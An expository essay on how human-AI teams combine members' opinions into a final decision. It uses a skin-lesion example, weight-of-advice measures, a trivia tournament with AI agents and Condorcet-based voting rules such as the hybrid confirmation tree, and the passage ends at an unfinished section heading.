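# Consensus and individual opinions in human-AI teams: how the final decision relates to members' advice

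## What members think, what they agree on and what the team decides

A human-AI team is a group of at least one person and at least one AI system working towards a shared goal. Some teams fly simulated aircraft or play video games. Others answer questions, such as whether a scan shows a tumour or whether a borrower will repay a loan. In the second kind of team, each member may reach an answer separately, and the team has to act on one answer even if they differ. Psychologists studied how groups of people do this long before AI systems could take part. Most experiments with AI members are only a few years old, and they use the psychologists' methods but define their terms rather loosely.

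Five concepts are often confused. An initial opinion is what a member thinks before seeing any other member's view. For an AI system, this is just the answer it outputs for the case and doesn't imply an inner life. Advice is an opinion that one member offers to another, who is free to ignore it. A revised opinion is what a member thinks after hearing the others, even if it hasn't changed. Consensus is a state in which the members accept the same answer. The team decision is the answer or action that counts as the team's, however the members arrived at it and whether or not they reached consensus.

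### Three opinions on one lesion

Suppose a doctor looks at a photograph of a skin lesion and thinks it is benign. An AI system classifies it as malignant. A second doctor, who has seen neither answer, also thinks it is malignant. Now suppose these three initial opinions stay the same and only the arrangement changes.

If the first doctor has the final call, meaning she alone decides for the team, the other two opinions are advice. The team decision is whatever she chooses after hearing them. She may stay with "benign" even though the other two members say "malignant", or their advice may persuade her to change her answer.

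A majority vote gives "malignant" by two to one. The first doctor doesn't have to change her mind, or even learn what the others thought. If the hospital lets only the doctors vote, though, the count is one to one and somebody has to break the tie, so the result can depend on whether the AI system votes or only advises.

Under a rule of unanimity, the three opinions produce no decision, so the outcome depends on the team's rule for deadlocks. If the rule is "no surgery unless all three agree", the team treats the patient as though the lesion were benign. Given the same three opinions, a team whose rule is "biopsy unless all three agree that it is benign" sends the patient for a biopsy.

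Discussion is harder to predict because it can change the members' opinions. One doctor may change her mind when a colleague points out an irregular border she missed, or he may change his when she tells him that the patient injured the spot last week. A simple image classifier will not change its answer, since it cannot take in an argument, while a chatbot may change its answer under pressure whether or not the pressure is justified. Discussion may also change nobody's mind. In every case, the members still need a way to turn their opinions into a decision. In an experiment reported in *Knowledge-Certainty Diversity Predicts Human-Human and Human-AI Open-Ended Discussion Synergy* (2025), sixty people each worked alone on 42 internal medicine questions, with no AI system involved. Some of them then discussed the questions in groups of three, without being required to reach consensus, and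 each person finalised an answer individually. This produced three final opinions per question but no team decision. The researchers had cut the questions down to two options each so that they themselves could apply a majority vote to the answers.

### Working back from the decision

Now suppose that someone opens the patient's file a year later and finds a single word, "malignant". Quite different histories end with that word.

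| How the team arrived at "malignant" | What the first doctor believed at the end |
| --- | --- |
| All three members thought so from the start | Malignant |
| The first doctor had the final call, and the advice persuaded her | Malignant |
| The first doctor had the final call and chose the safer course, because a missed cancer would be worse than an unneeded operation | Probably benign |
| The first doctor had the final call and followed the AI system, because overruling it meant writing a justification | Benign |
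| The second doctor had the final call and rejected her advice | Benign |
| The members voted | Benign |
| The members discussed the case, and she changed her mind | Malignant |
| The members discussed the case, and she gave way so that the meeting could end | Benign |
| The AI system's classification took effect automatically, and neither doctor stepped in | Unknown: she may never have looked |

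In the row about the safer course, even one person's decision can differ from her opinion. A doctor who puts the chance of malignancy at 30 percent believes that the lesion is probably benign, but she should still treat it as malignant if missing a cancer is more than about 2.3 times (70/30) as bad as operating unnecessarily. So even when someone decides freely and alone, the decision does not show what that person thought was true.

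The other two members' opinions are no easier to recover. If the second doctor saw the AI system's output before forming a view, it may have influenced his "malignant", and the two matching opinions on file then carry less information than two formed separately. Opinions are independent when members form them without seeing each other's and no common cause links their errors. A biopsy result would not show how the team reached its decision either, because any row of the table can end in a correct answer. Inferring a good process from a good result is what psychologists call outcome bias.

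In *Competent but Rigid* (2023), groups of teachers ranked essays together with an AI system called AESER, which answered their questions from templates. Every group but one ended with the ranking AESER had proposed at the start. This match alone doesn't show that the teachers deferred to AESER, because they might have ranked the essays that way on their own or been convinced by its explanations. Some teachers also used AESER as a tiebreaker when two of them disagreed, which is different from these three explanations.

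### Three uses of the word "consensus"

The table also shows why "the team reached a consensus" is ambiguous. It can mean that the members share a belief, as when all three think the lesion is malignant, or only that they accept the decision, as when the first doctor still thinks it is benign but tells the others to go ahead. Research on all-human groups has long treated these separately. *Revision, Weighting, and commitment in consensus group judgment* (Sniezek and Henry, 1990) covers both members' commitment to a group judgment and the revision of their opinions.

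*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment in which people accepted their group's choice without much belief in it. Groups of 24 played 40 rounds of a game in which random pairs each described the same abstract shape, then saw the partner's description and a score for how similar the two were. The researchers varied how many of the 24 were AI agents, built on the model Qwen2.5-VL-32B. The final descriptions were about as alike in groups with 18 agents as in groups with three, but people in the agent-heavy groups reported less agreement with the description their group had settled on. The evidence is thin, because a group with 18 agents had only six people, and because a description of an abstract shape is a convention, unlike a diagnosis, which is right or wrong. The consensus measure also averages the similarity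 between every pair of members. In a group of 18 agents and six people, 153 of the 276 pairs consist of two agents and only 15 consist of two people, so the score can be high even when the people are reluctant.

A body's rules can also formally require consensus. Electropedia's entry *consensus* (2013), part of an online vocabulary for electrical engineering, takes its definition from an international guide to standards-making: "general agreement, characterized by the absence of sustained opposition to substantial issues". A note adds that this need not imply unanimity, so the team could satisfy this part of the definition if the first doctor recorded her doubt and let the matter go. But the definition also requires a process that seeks to take every party's views into account and to reconcile conflicting arguments. A two-to-one vote that nobody contests afterwards would not meet that requirement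 if nobody had listened to the first doctor's reasons. An observer who knows only that all three members signed the form therefore cannot tell whether they reached consensus in this sense.

### The judge-advisor system

Opinions are hard to recover afterwards, so an experimenter has to record them at the time. The standard design is the judge-advisor system, which researchers trace to Sniezek and Buckley's *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making* (1995). The judge makes an initial judgment, receives advice from the advisor, and then makes a final judgment. Only the final judgment counts as the decision. The judge need not outrank the advisor or know more, and experimenters often assign the roles at random. People filled both roles in the original work, but in much recent work an AI system gives the advice.

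With numerical judgments, the three steps allow a simple measure of how far the advice moved the judge:

weight of advice = (final judgment − initial judgment) / (advice − initial judgment)

Suppose the first doctor initially puts the chance of malignancy at 20 percent, the AI system outputs 80 percent, and her final figure is 35 percent. The weight she gave the advice is (35 − 20) / (80 − 20), or 0.25, which means she moved a quarter of the way toward the system's figure. If she calls a lesion malignant only above 50 percent, her decision is still "benign". The advice changed her opinion, but someone who saw only her decisions would conclude that she had ignored it.

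Yes-or-no answers can miss a change of opinion, so experimenters often ask for confidence as well. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants read a profile of a person, made a binary prediction and rated their confidence on a seven-point scale. They then saw an AI system's prediction with an explanation in ordinary language, and gave their own prediction and confidence rating again. A participant who gives the same answer but whose confidence drops from six to three has revised their opinion without changing their decision.

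Some studies of human-AI teams leave out the person's initial judgment. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) describe a four-step cycle: a case arrives, the AI system recommends an action, the person decides, and the person's action earns a reward or a penalty. They call the pair a team, although the recommendation has no effect unless the person adopts it. In their experiment, players judged whether box-like objects were defective, with recommendations from a program named Marvin that was initially right 80 percent of the time. The researchers generated the correct labels at random, so nobody could learn to judge the boxes. Players could learn which sorts of box Marvin tended to get wrong, and for a fee they could buy the correct answer instead of accepting Marvin's. Because Marvin's opinion was about the box and the player's was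 about Marvin, they never held opinions on the same question and could not agree or disagree.

Sometimes the opposite happens, and the only opinion is the human's. *The Value of AI Advice* (2024) describes an AI adviser that sometimes withholds its recommendation. When it does, the expert's initial decision becomes "the human-AI team's final decision". The phrase is technically correct, since this is the answer the team gave, but the decision reflects only one person's initial opinion.

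### Who holds the decision in practice

In most research on human-AI decisions, a person gets advice from an AI and then makes the final decision. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) describes this arrangement as the most widely used in research and practice, and *Beyond AI advice* (2026) calls it the dominant way to deploy predictive AI alongside human experts.

*What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) covers 54 studies from 53 experimental papers dated before April 2025 that had the phrase "human-AI team" in the title or keywords. It sorts the studies by how members depended on each other, whether their roles were interchangeable, who led and how they communicated. In 18 studies, the human's role was to accept or reject an AI recommendation and make the final decision. The largest of the five main clusters, called AI Assistant, also happens to contain 18 studies, and in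 that cluster only the human may make the final decision. Across all 54 studies, the AI had an advising task in 32 and a managing task in two, while humans had an advising task in four and a managing task in 20.

The dominant arrangement accounts for only a third of the studies, partly because many teams in the survey had no single answer to settle. Sixteen papers used teamwork games such as *Rocket League*, a football game played with cars, where the members just try to score goals. Nearly all the studies in which teams had to classify objects, a task closer to the lesion case, fall in the AI Assistant cluster. The search will also have missed experiments in which a person decides based on AI advice but the pair isn't called a team. However, one author did all the sorting, and some of the categories had to be stretched somewhat to fit an AI member.

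In the survey, Hughes and Habli looked for teams whose members each contribute without interacting with the others, a form known as pooled interdependence, and found none. A plain vote on separately formed opinions would fit this description. Researchers study such votes among people and AI systems, as in *Beyond AI advice*, but no study in the survey's sample that used the word "team" tested one.

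The survey also illustrates how loosely the field uses "consensus", which sometimes means at most that the human members agreed. Hughes and Habli describe a quiz team of three or four people and one AI system as reaching a consensus, but in their table of roles the AI suggests an answer and the people make the final group decision. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) likewise use "Final Consensus Guess" for a trivia tournament answer that the human players alone chose after seeing two AI guesses, and that could contradict both.

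*Advice from artificial intelligence* (Baines, Dalal and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes advisory AI, which leaves the decision to a person, from systems that act unless a human overseer overrides them and systems that act with little or no human input. *As Confidence Aligns* describes another arrangement, in which the AI system is a peer. In its stock selection example, the person and the AI each suggest a price, and the final decision depends on how closely the two suggestions agree.

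Designers of human-AI teams disagree about how to turn members' opinions into a decision. Some think one person should hear the AI system's advice and then make the final decision, so that somebody weighs the advice and is responsible for the result. Others think people and AI systems should judge the case separately and have their answers combined by a fixed rule, so that one member's error can't spread to the others beforehand. A third view is that the members should talk until they agree on an answer, because each may know something the others need.

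## The view that one person should decide after hearing the AI

Much of the case for letting one person make the final decision is about responsibility, and it doesn't require that person to be more accurate than the AI system. If the first doctor in the skin lesion example makes the final decision and orders an unneeded operation, the patient knows whom to ask for reasons, and the hospital can retrain or discipline her. After a vote, each doctor can blame the other votes, and nobody can discipline the AI system.

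A person who expects to answer for a decision may take more care over it. In *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla predicted that managers would analyse information more critically for reporting decisions, which they have to justify to an evaluator, than for operating decisions. This was a prediction, not a result, and accountability can also encourage people to defer to the AI. If a doctor has to write a justification for overruling the AI system but not for following it, following it is the safest course for the doctor's career.

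The person may also have information that the AI system was not given. The doctor knows that the patient injured the spot last week, which the classifier can't detect from the photograph. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models judges who receive an algorithm's risk score, and includes a term for whatever affects the judge's decision but not the score. The term can stand for information that only the judge has, or for noise. This ambiguity weakens the argument, because someone who sees only that a judge departed from the score can't tell whether she knew something relevant or was erratic. The argument is also weaker for a chatbot than for an image classifier, since the doctor can tell the chatbot about the injury.

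Whether to operate depends on the patient's values as well as the chance of malignancy. A violinist with a lesion on her fingertip may weigh a missed cancer against an unneeded operation differently from most patients. A doctor can ask her about this instead of relying on a fixed rule, which needs a threshold that somebody chose in advance. However, this argument assumes that the AI system's advice doesn't change the decider's own values. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports that the chatbot's advice influenced people's moral judgments even when it came without reasons.

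Finally, one person can always make a decision, even when the members give her contradictory advice, whereas a vote can tie and an attempt at unanimity can fail.

*The Value of AI Advice* points out that advice can improve an expert's decision only when it contradicts her initial opinion, and that experts spend time on each contradiction. The paper's AI adviser therefore withholds a recommendation when the likely improvement isn't worth the time. The most accurate AI system is therefore not always the best adviser, since a less accurate one may help more if it tends to be right on the cases that the expert gets wrong.

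### How advice enters the final call

Suppose a sales manager forecasts 40 units, sees an AI system's forecast of 60, and settles on 46. The weight of advice is (46 − 40) / (60 − 40), or 0.3. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the advice, and 1 would mean she adopted the AI's forecast.

The ratio can become very large when the advice is close to the initial forecast, and it is negative when the person moves away from the advice. If the AI system had forecast 41 and the manager had ended on 43, the weight would be 3, although she moved by only three units. If the AI system had forecast 60 and she had gone down to 38, it would be −0.1. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a 2025 study of dermatologists, cut the weights off at −1 and 1, so that moving away from the advice still counted as negative. *Strategic Advice in the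 Age of Personal AI* (2026) dropped all cases in which the advice was less than five units from the initial forecast and cut off the remaining weights at 0 and 1.

Different behavior can also produce the same average weight. If ten managers start at 40, see the AI's forecast of 60 and all move to 46, their average weight is 0.3. It is also 0.3 if three of them adopt the forecast and the other seven ignore it. In a 2026 conference talk, *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, Helmer, Ventura and colleagues separated these patterns in over 100,000 observations from 49 advice experiments, not all of which involved AI. Compromising was the most common response overall and full adoption was fairly rare, but in some experiments people declined the advice more often than they compromised.

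The AI's influence on a yes-or-no decision can't be measured as a distance. Counting how often the final answer matches the AI's overstates that influence, because the person would sometimes have given the same answer alone. In the model of judges described above, a judge follows the algorithm's recommendation with a certain probability and otherwise decides as she would have alone. Suppose she follows it in 40 percent of cases, and her own view matches it in 70 percent of the rest. Her decisions then match the recommendation 82 percent of the time (40 + 0.7 × 60), about twice as often as she followed it.

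### How much weight people give to advice

Studies usually find that people favour their own estimate over an adviser's. The largest synthesis, *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022), combined 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. People moved 32 percent of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37 percent when it was neutral and 48 percent when it suggested high quality. No other factor examined, such as the age or gender of the person deciding, made a separate difference to the overall weight people gave to advice. Bailey and colleagues searched the literature in 2020 and early 2021, before chatbots like ChatGPT existed, and did not limit the search to advice from algorithms.

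Psychologists call this habit egocentric discounting and generally regard it as a mistake, for a reason that takes a little arithmetic. Suppose that the errors of the person and the adviser are independent and that neither tends to guess too high or too low. The weight of advice that makes the squared error smallest on average is then

best weight = (person's error variance) / (person's error variance + adviser's error variance)

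If the person and the AI are equally accurate, the best weight on the AI's advice is 0.5. If the person's typical error is 10 units and the AI's is 5, the variances are 100 and 25, and the best weight is 0.8. This gives a typical error of about 4.5 units, which is better than either alone. With a weight of 0.3, the typical error is about 7.2 units, which is better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone.

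By the same formula, the best weight on the AI's advice is below 0.5 if the person is more accurate, perhaps because they know something the AI wasn't told. Whether a weight of 0.3 is a mistake therefore depends on how accurate each of them is, which people have to judge for themselves. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) asked people for the probability that a person in a photograph was over 21, and estimated how much weight each participant gave to an AI recommendation. The weights differed in the sensible direction, but only slightly. Participants who were 10 points more confident in their own estimates gave the AI about 0.03 less weight, and those who rated its accuracy 10 points higher gave it about 0.03 more.

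Other recent experiments with AI advice also mostly found that people compromised between their own judgment and the AI's. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), most participants who chose a pension portfolio moved towards the AI's recommendation but kept considerable weight on their initial choice, and they often made changes that the AI hadn't suggested. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, 69 people made 32 forecasts each. The average weight of advice was 0.41 for a "personal AI" and 0.44 for a human expert. Fitting one weight to all the forecasts together gave 0.55 for the personal AI, with a confidence interval from 0.36 to 0.70. The same people therefore favoured their own forecasts by the first measure but slightly favoured the AI's by the second. When participants saw forecasts from the personal AI and an "enterprise AI" together, their own initial forecast had a weight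 of only 0.35.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

For some years, researchers disagreed about whether people think less of advice because it comes from a machine. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey introduced the term "algorithm aversion" in a 2015 paper. According to MIT's *How we really judge AI*, the paper found that people are less forgiving of errors by AI than of errors by humans. People who had watched an algorithm make mistakes avoided it even when it forecast better than a person. *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo*, a 2026 paper that summarises this literature, reports that later work by the same researchers showed that even slight control over an imperfect algorithm reduces the aversion. This supports giving a person the final decision, at least as a way to get people to use the algorithm.

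Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found the opposite in *Algorithm Appreciation*. People gave more weight to the same kind of advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. The effect was weaker when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, and among professionals who made forecasts regularly. These professionals relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, which made them less accurate.

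These findings conflict less than their names suggest, because someone can prefer an algorithm's advice to a stranger's and still prefer their own judgment to both. For a doctor or manager who has already formed an opinion, the relevant comparison is between the algorithm's advice and her own judgment. Logg and colleagues' result for professionals is concerning because organisations tend to give professionals the final decision.

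Two meta-analyses have tried to explain when people prefer AI and when they prefer humans. MIT's article describes one that covers 163 studies, which found that people favour AI when they think it is more capable than humans and the matter doesn't seem to need attention to the individual. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises the other, which found that people generally prefer human advice when deciding whether to act on it, but rate human and AI advice about equally when only evaluating it. Both explain which source people prefer, rather than how much they let it change their decision.

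In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants decide on a donation after talking with a chatbot, after talking with another person, or without advice. Participants rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but also as more sycophantic. Yet donations did not differ between the three conditions. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) report a trial with 2,302 people in the UK. Of those who discussed a personal matter with the model GPT-4o for 20 minutes, 75 percent later reported following its advice. But people may follow advice to do what they were going to do anyway, just as the judge's decisions often match a recommendation she has ignored. Maier and colleagues' comparison with people who got no advice is therefore the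 better test of influence, though it covers only one kind of decision.

*Advice taking in medical decision making* (Kostopoulou, 2026), the most recent review, calls egocentric discounting one of the most consistent findings in the literature. It reports that algorithm aversion "is not always borne out", that some studies find a preference for algorithms, and that nobody has yet directly compared clinicians' preferences for human and algorithmic advice. In *Meta-analysis*, Shalvi (2023) asked other researchers for data for a meta-analysis of how much weight people give to algorithmic advice, but the results don't seem to have appeared.

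A person with the final call will probably give an AI system's advice less weight than an equally good source deserves, but probably won't ignore it simply because it comes from a machine. How much this worsens decisions depends on the task. It did rather little harm in a trivia tournament that provides unusually detailed evidence.

### The trivia tournament

In May 2026, Gor and colleagues published the results of two tournaments in which 23 experienced trivia players, in nine teams, played 24 games alongside 16 AI agents. Entrants in an open competition had built the agents on models such as GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3, which are far weaker than the models of late 2026. The agents' accuracy ranged from 30 to 80 percent. Before playing, each team drafted two agents, knowing them only by nicknames like "Magicarp".

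The main data are 1,440 decisions on bonus questions. The human players first conferred and gave an answer that didn't count towards their score. They then saw an answer from each of their two agents, with a confidence score and an explanation, and gave a final answer, which did count. They could keep their first answer, adopt one of the agents' answers or give a new one.

| Answer | Correct |
| --- | --- |
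| The humans' first answer | 42.8% |
| One of the two AIs, picked at random | 59.4% |
| The better AI on each question | 77.6% |
| At least one of these three answers | 81.2% |
| The final answer | 81.7% |

The third row is a demanding standard because it assumes someone who always knows which of the two AIs to believe. The teams beat it by about four points. They also slightly beat the fourth row, which is the limit for anyone who can only choose among the initial answers. They could exceed that limit because they sometimes reached a correct answer that neither they nor the AIs had given at first.

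This is good evidence for letting humans decide after hearing the AI, but it has limits. Up to three people who could talk to each other made the final decision, so the tournament doesn't show what one person would have done. Gor and colleagues also had the questions written so that humans and AI systems would have different weaknesses, which makes cooperation more likely to help. The best agent was right about 80 percent of the time by itself, close to the teams' 81.7 percent. Most teams could not have used it on every question, because the draft divided the agents among them. But an organisation that can buy the best system would have gained little from adding the humans.

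When both AIs gave the same correct answer, teams switched to it 82 percent of the time, compared with an average of 68 percent. When the AIs disagreed, teams switched only 45 percent of the time, even if one AI was right. *Navigating AI Convergence in Human–AI Teams* likewise found, in four experiments on face recognition and hiring, that people accepted AI advice more often when signals from human and AI team members agreed, and when they had chosen to ask for the advice.

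Teams did worst when the humans' first answer was wrong and one AI supported it while the other AI had the right answer. They failed to adopt the right answer in 20 of these 31 cases (64.5 percent), though with so few cases the exact percentage means little. Teams made this mistake about 19 times in all the other cases combined, so this rare situation accounted for roughly half of the tournament's failures to take good advice.

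### What the tournament's error rates count

Overall, Gor and colleagues report that humans gave up a correct answer for an AI's wrong one in 1.7 percent of cases (over-reliance), and were wrong and failed to adopt an AI's correct answer in 3.9 percent (under-reliance). Both rates are probably too low, because their denominators seem to include cases in which the error could not have happened.

The over-reliance rate of 1.7 percent is about 11 of the 666 cases in which the humans' first answer was right. The two AIs agreed in 421 of the 666. They agreed on a wrong answer in at most 62 of those, because there were only 62 cases in which neither AI supported the humans. So in at least 359 cases, the humans and both AIs were all correct, and there was no wrong advice to follow. Without these cases, the over-reliance rate is about 11 out of at most 307, or at least 3.6 percent.

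The 3.9 percent is about 39 cases out of 998. But the accuracy table implies that the humans were wrong while an AI was right on only 38.4 percent of questions (81.2 − 42.8), or about 553 of the 1,440 decisions. Thirty-nine failures in 553 opportunities would be about 7 percent. The number of opportunities is somewhat higher under the paper's formal definition, which only requires the right answer to appear in an AI's explanation. The paper also reports that humans adopted a correct AI answer 94.4 percent of the time, which suggests a failure rate of 5.6 percent. The two denominators add up to 1,664, more than the total number of decisions, so the exact rate is uncertain. On any of these counts, the teams made few such errors, and under-reliance was the more common one.

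A more surprising number is the 100 percent accuracy that Gor and colleagues report for teams that followed an answer on which both AIs agreed. It doesn't mean that the AIs were always right when they agreed. The figure covers only cases in which the team changed its answer and at least one of the original answers, human or AI, was correct. If the humans and both AIs were all wrong, the case was left out, however confidently the team adopted the AIs' shared mistake. The only way to score below 100 percent was to abandon a correct answer for a wrong one that both AIs gave, and the detailed results record no such case. (The main text does say that over-reliance rose above 10 percent when the AIs agreed on a wrong answer. This may refer to the 62 cases in which neither AI supported the humans' correct answer, where the rate was 12.9 percent.)

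The risk of following the AIs is better judged from the cases where the humans had no answer or weren't confident in theirs. They then adopted an AI's answer 96.3 percent of the time, and the AI was right in 73.4 percent of these cases. Following it was still sensible for players who had nothing better, but it was risky.

The tournament also tested a different kind of final decision, in which humans chose whether to let an AI answer without knowing what it would say. On "tossup" questions, any player could buzz in, and a wrong answer could lose the team points. Teams could mute an AI teammate, and one did so immediately after an agent answered "Willy Wonka" with 90 percent confidence when the correct answer was Christ. Gor and colleagues estimate that muting raised the scores of eight of the nine teams, and that they achieved 79 percent of the gain possible with perfect foresight. However,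 73 percent of the mutings came later than ideal, often after the AI had already lost points.

### The main objection

The arguments for a single decider are reasons to give a person authority, but they aren't evidence that she will use the advice well. For example, a doctor's private knowledge improves her decisions only if she overrules the AI mainly when she has such knowledge. If she overrules it just as often on a hunch, the team loses the AI's accuracy and gains little from what she knows.

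*Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (Zonca, Giampino and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for this worry. In the study, 89 people judged the direction in which dots were moving on a screen and stated their confidence. They then saw the answer and confidence of one of seven artificial advisers and made a final judgment. Zonca and colleagues used a statistical model to calculate the best possible judgments from the same information, and compared the participants' judgments with these. The participants adapted to the different advisers, and advice generally made them more accurate, but they fell well short of the model's performance. They gave too much weight to their own judgment and confidence, and they didn't apply what they knew about each adviser consistently from one trial to the next.

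In a second experiment, Zonca and colleagues told participants how accurate and how well calibrated they and each adviser were, and the errors persisted. The shortfall was particularly large with the better advisers, which is a bad sign for this arrangement as AI systems improve. However, the task left out most of the reasons for having a human decide. The participants had no private knowledge about the dots and no values to weigh, and nobody held them accountable as a hospital would a doctor. To find out whether people do better where those things matter, researchers have to measure separately how often people accept right advice and how often they accept wrong advice.

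## The view that independent judgments should be combined by a rule

The statistical model that outperformed the people in Zonca and colleagues' study is a form of aggregation, a fixed rule that turns separate opinions into one answer. Supporters of aggregation think the team should simply use the rule. Each person then has to judge only the case, not the AI.

Part of their argument is that members who make mistakes for different reasons will usually make them on different cases, so the other members can outvote each mistake. For example, a doctor might misjudge one patient's lesion because she is tired, while a classifier misjudges another's because of odd lighting. Members who judge separately also can't mislead each other. When people judge in sequence, Berger, Analytis and colleagues note in *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), early opinions can sway later ones until the whole group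 is stuck with a wrong answer. *Beyond AI advice* adds that people who always see the AI's answer first may get worse at judging cases themselves.

A rule can also be inspected, unlike the reasoning of a doctor who weighs advice in her head. A hospital that adopts "two votes out of three" can estimate beforehand how often the rule will be wrong and check afterwards that staff followed it.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

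The mathematics goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's 1785 essay on majority decisions. His jury theorem covers questions with two possible answers, one of them right. It assumes that every judge has the same probability of picking the right answer and that the judges' errors are independent. If that probability is above one half, a majority is more likely to be right than a single judge, and its accuracy approaches 100 percent as the group grows. If the probability is below one half, adding judges makes the majority less likely to be right.

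If three independent judges are each right 70 percent of the time, the chance that all three are right is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.343. Exactly two of them can be right in three ways, each with a probability of 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.147, which adds 0.441. The majority is therefore right 78.4 percent of the time, more often than any single judge. Adding two more such judges would raise this to 83.7 percent. If three judges were each right only 40 percent of the time, their majority would be right 35.2 percent of the time.

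Nothing in the theorem requires the judges to be human, so a team can replace one of the three with an AI system.

### The hybrid confirmation tree

Berger and colleagues propose a cheap way to do this, which they call the hybrid confirmation tree:

1. A human and an AI system judge the case separately.
2. If they agree, their answer is the team decision.
3. If they differ, a second human judges the case, and that person's answer is the team decision.

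With two possible answers, the tree always gives the same result as a majority vote of the two humans and the AI. If the first human and the AI agree, they already have a majority, so the team doesn't need to collect the second human's vote. If they differ, the second human's vote decides the outcome. The AI's answer is therefore chosen only when at least one human has reached the same answer.

To find the tree's accuracy, let *h* be the accuracy of each human and *a* the accuracy of the AI, and assume that all errors are independent. The tree gives the right answer in three situations:

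- The first human and the AI are both right, with probability *ha*.
- The first human is right, the AI is wrong and the second human is right, with probability *h*(1 − *a*)*h*.
- The first human is wrong, the AI is right and the second human is right, with probability (1 − *h*)*ah*.

These add up to

accuracy of the tree = h² + 2h(1 − h)a

The first term covers cases where both humans are right, so the AI's answer makes no difference. The second covers cases where exactly one human is right, so the AI's vote decides the outcome.

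For humans who are right 70 percent of the time, the formula becomes 0.49 + 0.42*a*:

| AI alone | Hybrid confirmation tree | Majority of three humans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 74.2% | 78.4% |
| 70% | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| 80% | 82.6% | 78.4% |
| 90% | 86.8% | 78.4% |
| 95% | 88.9% | 78.4% |
| 100% | 91.0% | 78.4% |

When the AI is 80 percent accurate, the tree does better than the AI and better than three humans. When the AI is 95 percent accurate, the tree still does much better than the humans but about six points worse than the AI alone.

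### The point at which the AI does better alone

The AI and the tree are equally accurate when *a* = *h*² + 2*h*(1 − *h*)*a*. Solving for *a* gives

a = h² / (h² + (1 − h)²)

For *h* = 0.7 this is 0.49/0.58, or about 0.845. The tree departs from the AI's answer only when both humans contradict it, so it does better than the AI alone only if the humans are usually right in those cases. They are if the AI is 80 percent accurate. If the AI is 95 percent accurate, the two humans correct an AI error in 2.45 percent of all cases (0.49 × 0.05) but overrule a right answer in 8.55 percent (0.09 × 0.95).

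In this example, the tree is the most accurate of the three arrangements only while the AI's accuracy is between 70 and 84.5 percent. Below that range, a third human would be a better voter than the AI. Above it, the humans' votes do more harm than good. The upper limit rises to about 94 percent if the humans are right 80 percent of the time, and to nearly 99 percent if they are right 90 percent of the time. But AI systems improve much faster than doctors do, so if a team adopts the tree for its accuracy, the AI will probably pass the limit at some point, and the team will not notice unless it keeps measuring. After that, the reason to keep the tree, despite its lower accuracy, is that people want a human to have reached every decision.

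Berger and colleagues' data suggest that many teams have already passed it. They used six published datasets in which people and an AI had judged the same cases: two on skin cancer, two on geopolitical forecasting, one on deepfake videos and one on whether defendants would be rearrested. Only one of the AI systems was a language model; the others were image classifiers and statistical regressions. For each case, the researchers paired people who had judged it separately and worked out what decision the tree would have produced.

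The tree beat a majority of three humans in all six datasets, by 2.3 percentage points for rearrests and by 10.4 points for one of the skin cancer sets. It also beat majorities of 15 humans. But it lost to the AI alone in all six, including the rearrest data, where the AI was only slightly better than the people. These results were calculated from old answers, and nobody was working under the rule when they gave them. A doctor who knows that an AI and perhaps a colleague will check her answer may look at the photograph less carefully than one who thinks she is deciding alone.

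The rule can also be adjusted to miss fewer cancers or to raise fewer false alarms. Most classifiers output a probability, which counts as a "malignant" vote if it is above a chosen threshold. At a threshold of zero, the AI always votes "malignant", so the team's decision is "malignant" if either doctor says so. At the opposite extreme, the AI never votes "malignant", so the team's decision is "malignant" only if both doctors say so. Thresholds in between give results between these extremes, and the hospital can choose one by considering how bad each kind of error is.

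### Weighted votes

A majority vote counts a 95 percent AI and a 70 percent doctor equally, which seems wasteful. If the errors are independent and the two answers are equally likely beforehand, the most accurate rule gives each member a weight equal to the logarithm of the odds that the member is right, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and picks the answer with the greater total. A 70 percent doctor gets a weight of 0.85, an 80 percent AI gets 1.39 and a 95 percent AI gets 2.94. Two doctors together have 1.69, so they can outvote the first AI but not the second. The AI's weight overtakes theirs at an accuracy of 84.5 percent, which is the limit derived above. (For numerical estimates, the counterpart is a weighted average that uses the formula for the best weight on advice.)

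With fixed weights, a team of two such doctors and an AI therefore gains nothing over choosing between a simple majority vote and the AI alone. The weights have to vary from case to case, usually according to how confident each member claims to be. Suppose one of the doctors occasionally recognises a lesion and says she is 99 percent sure. If she is right 99 percent of the time in those cases, her weight is 4.60, enough to outvote the 95 percent AI and her colleague combined. If she is right only 80 percent of the time when she says "99 percent", the rule will let her overrule better judges.

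A program can learn from past cases how much weight to give each member's stated confidence. Steyvers and colleagues published an early system of this kind in 2022, a Bayesian model for combining human and machine judgments. As Berger and colleagues point out, such methods need a lot of training data, which many organisations don't have. A plain majority vote uses no estimated weights, so it avoids the errors that a small or unusual sample can introduce into them.

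### Doctors and language models

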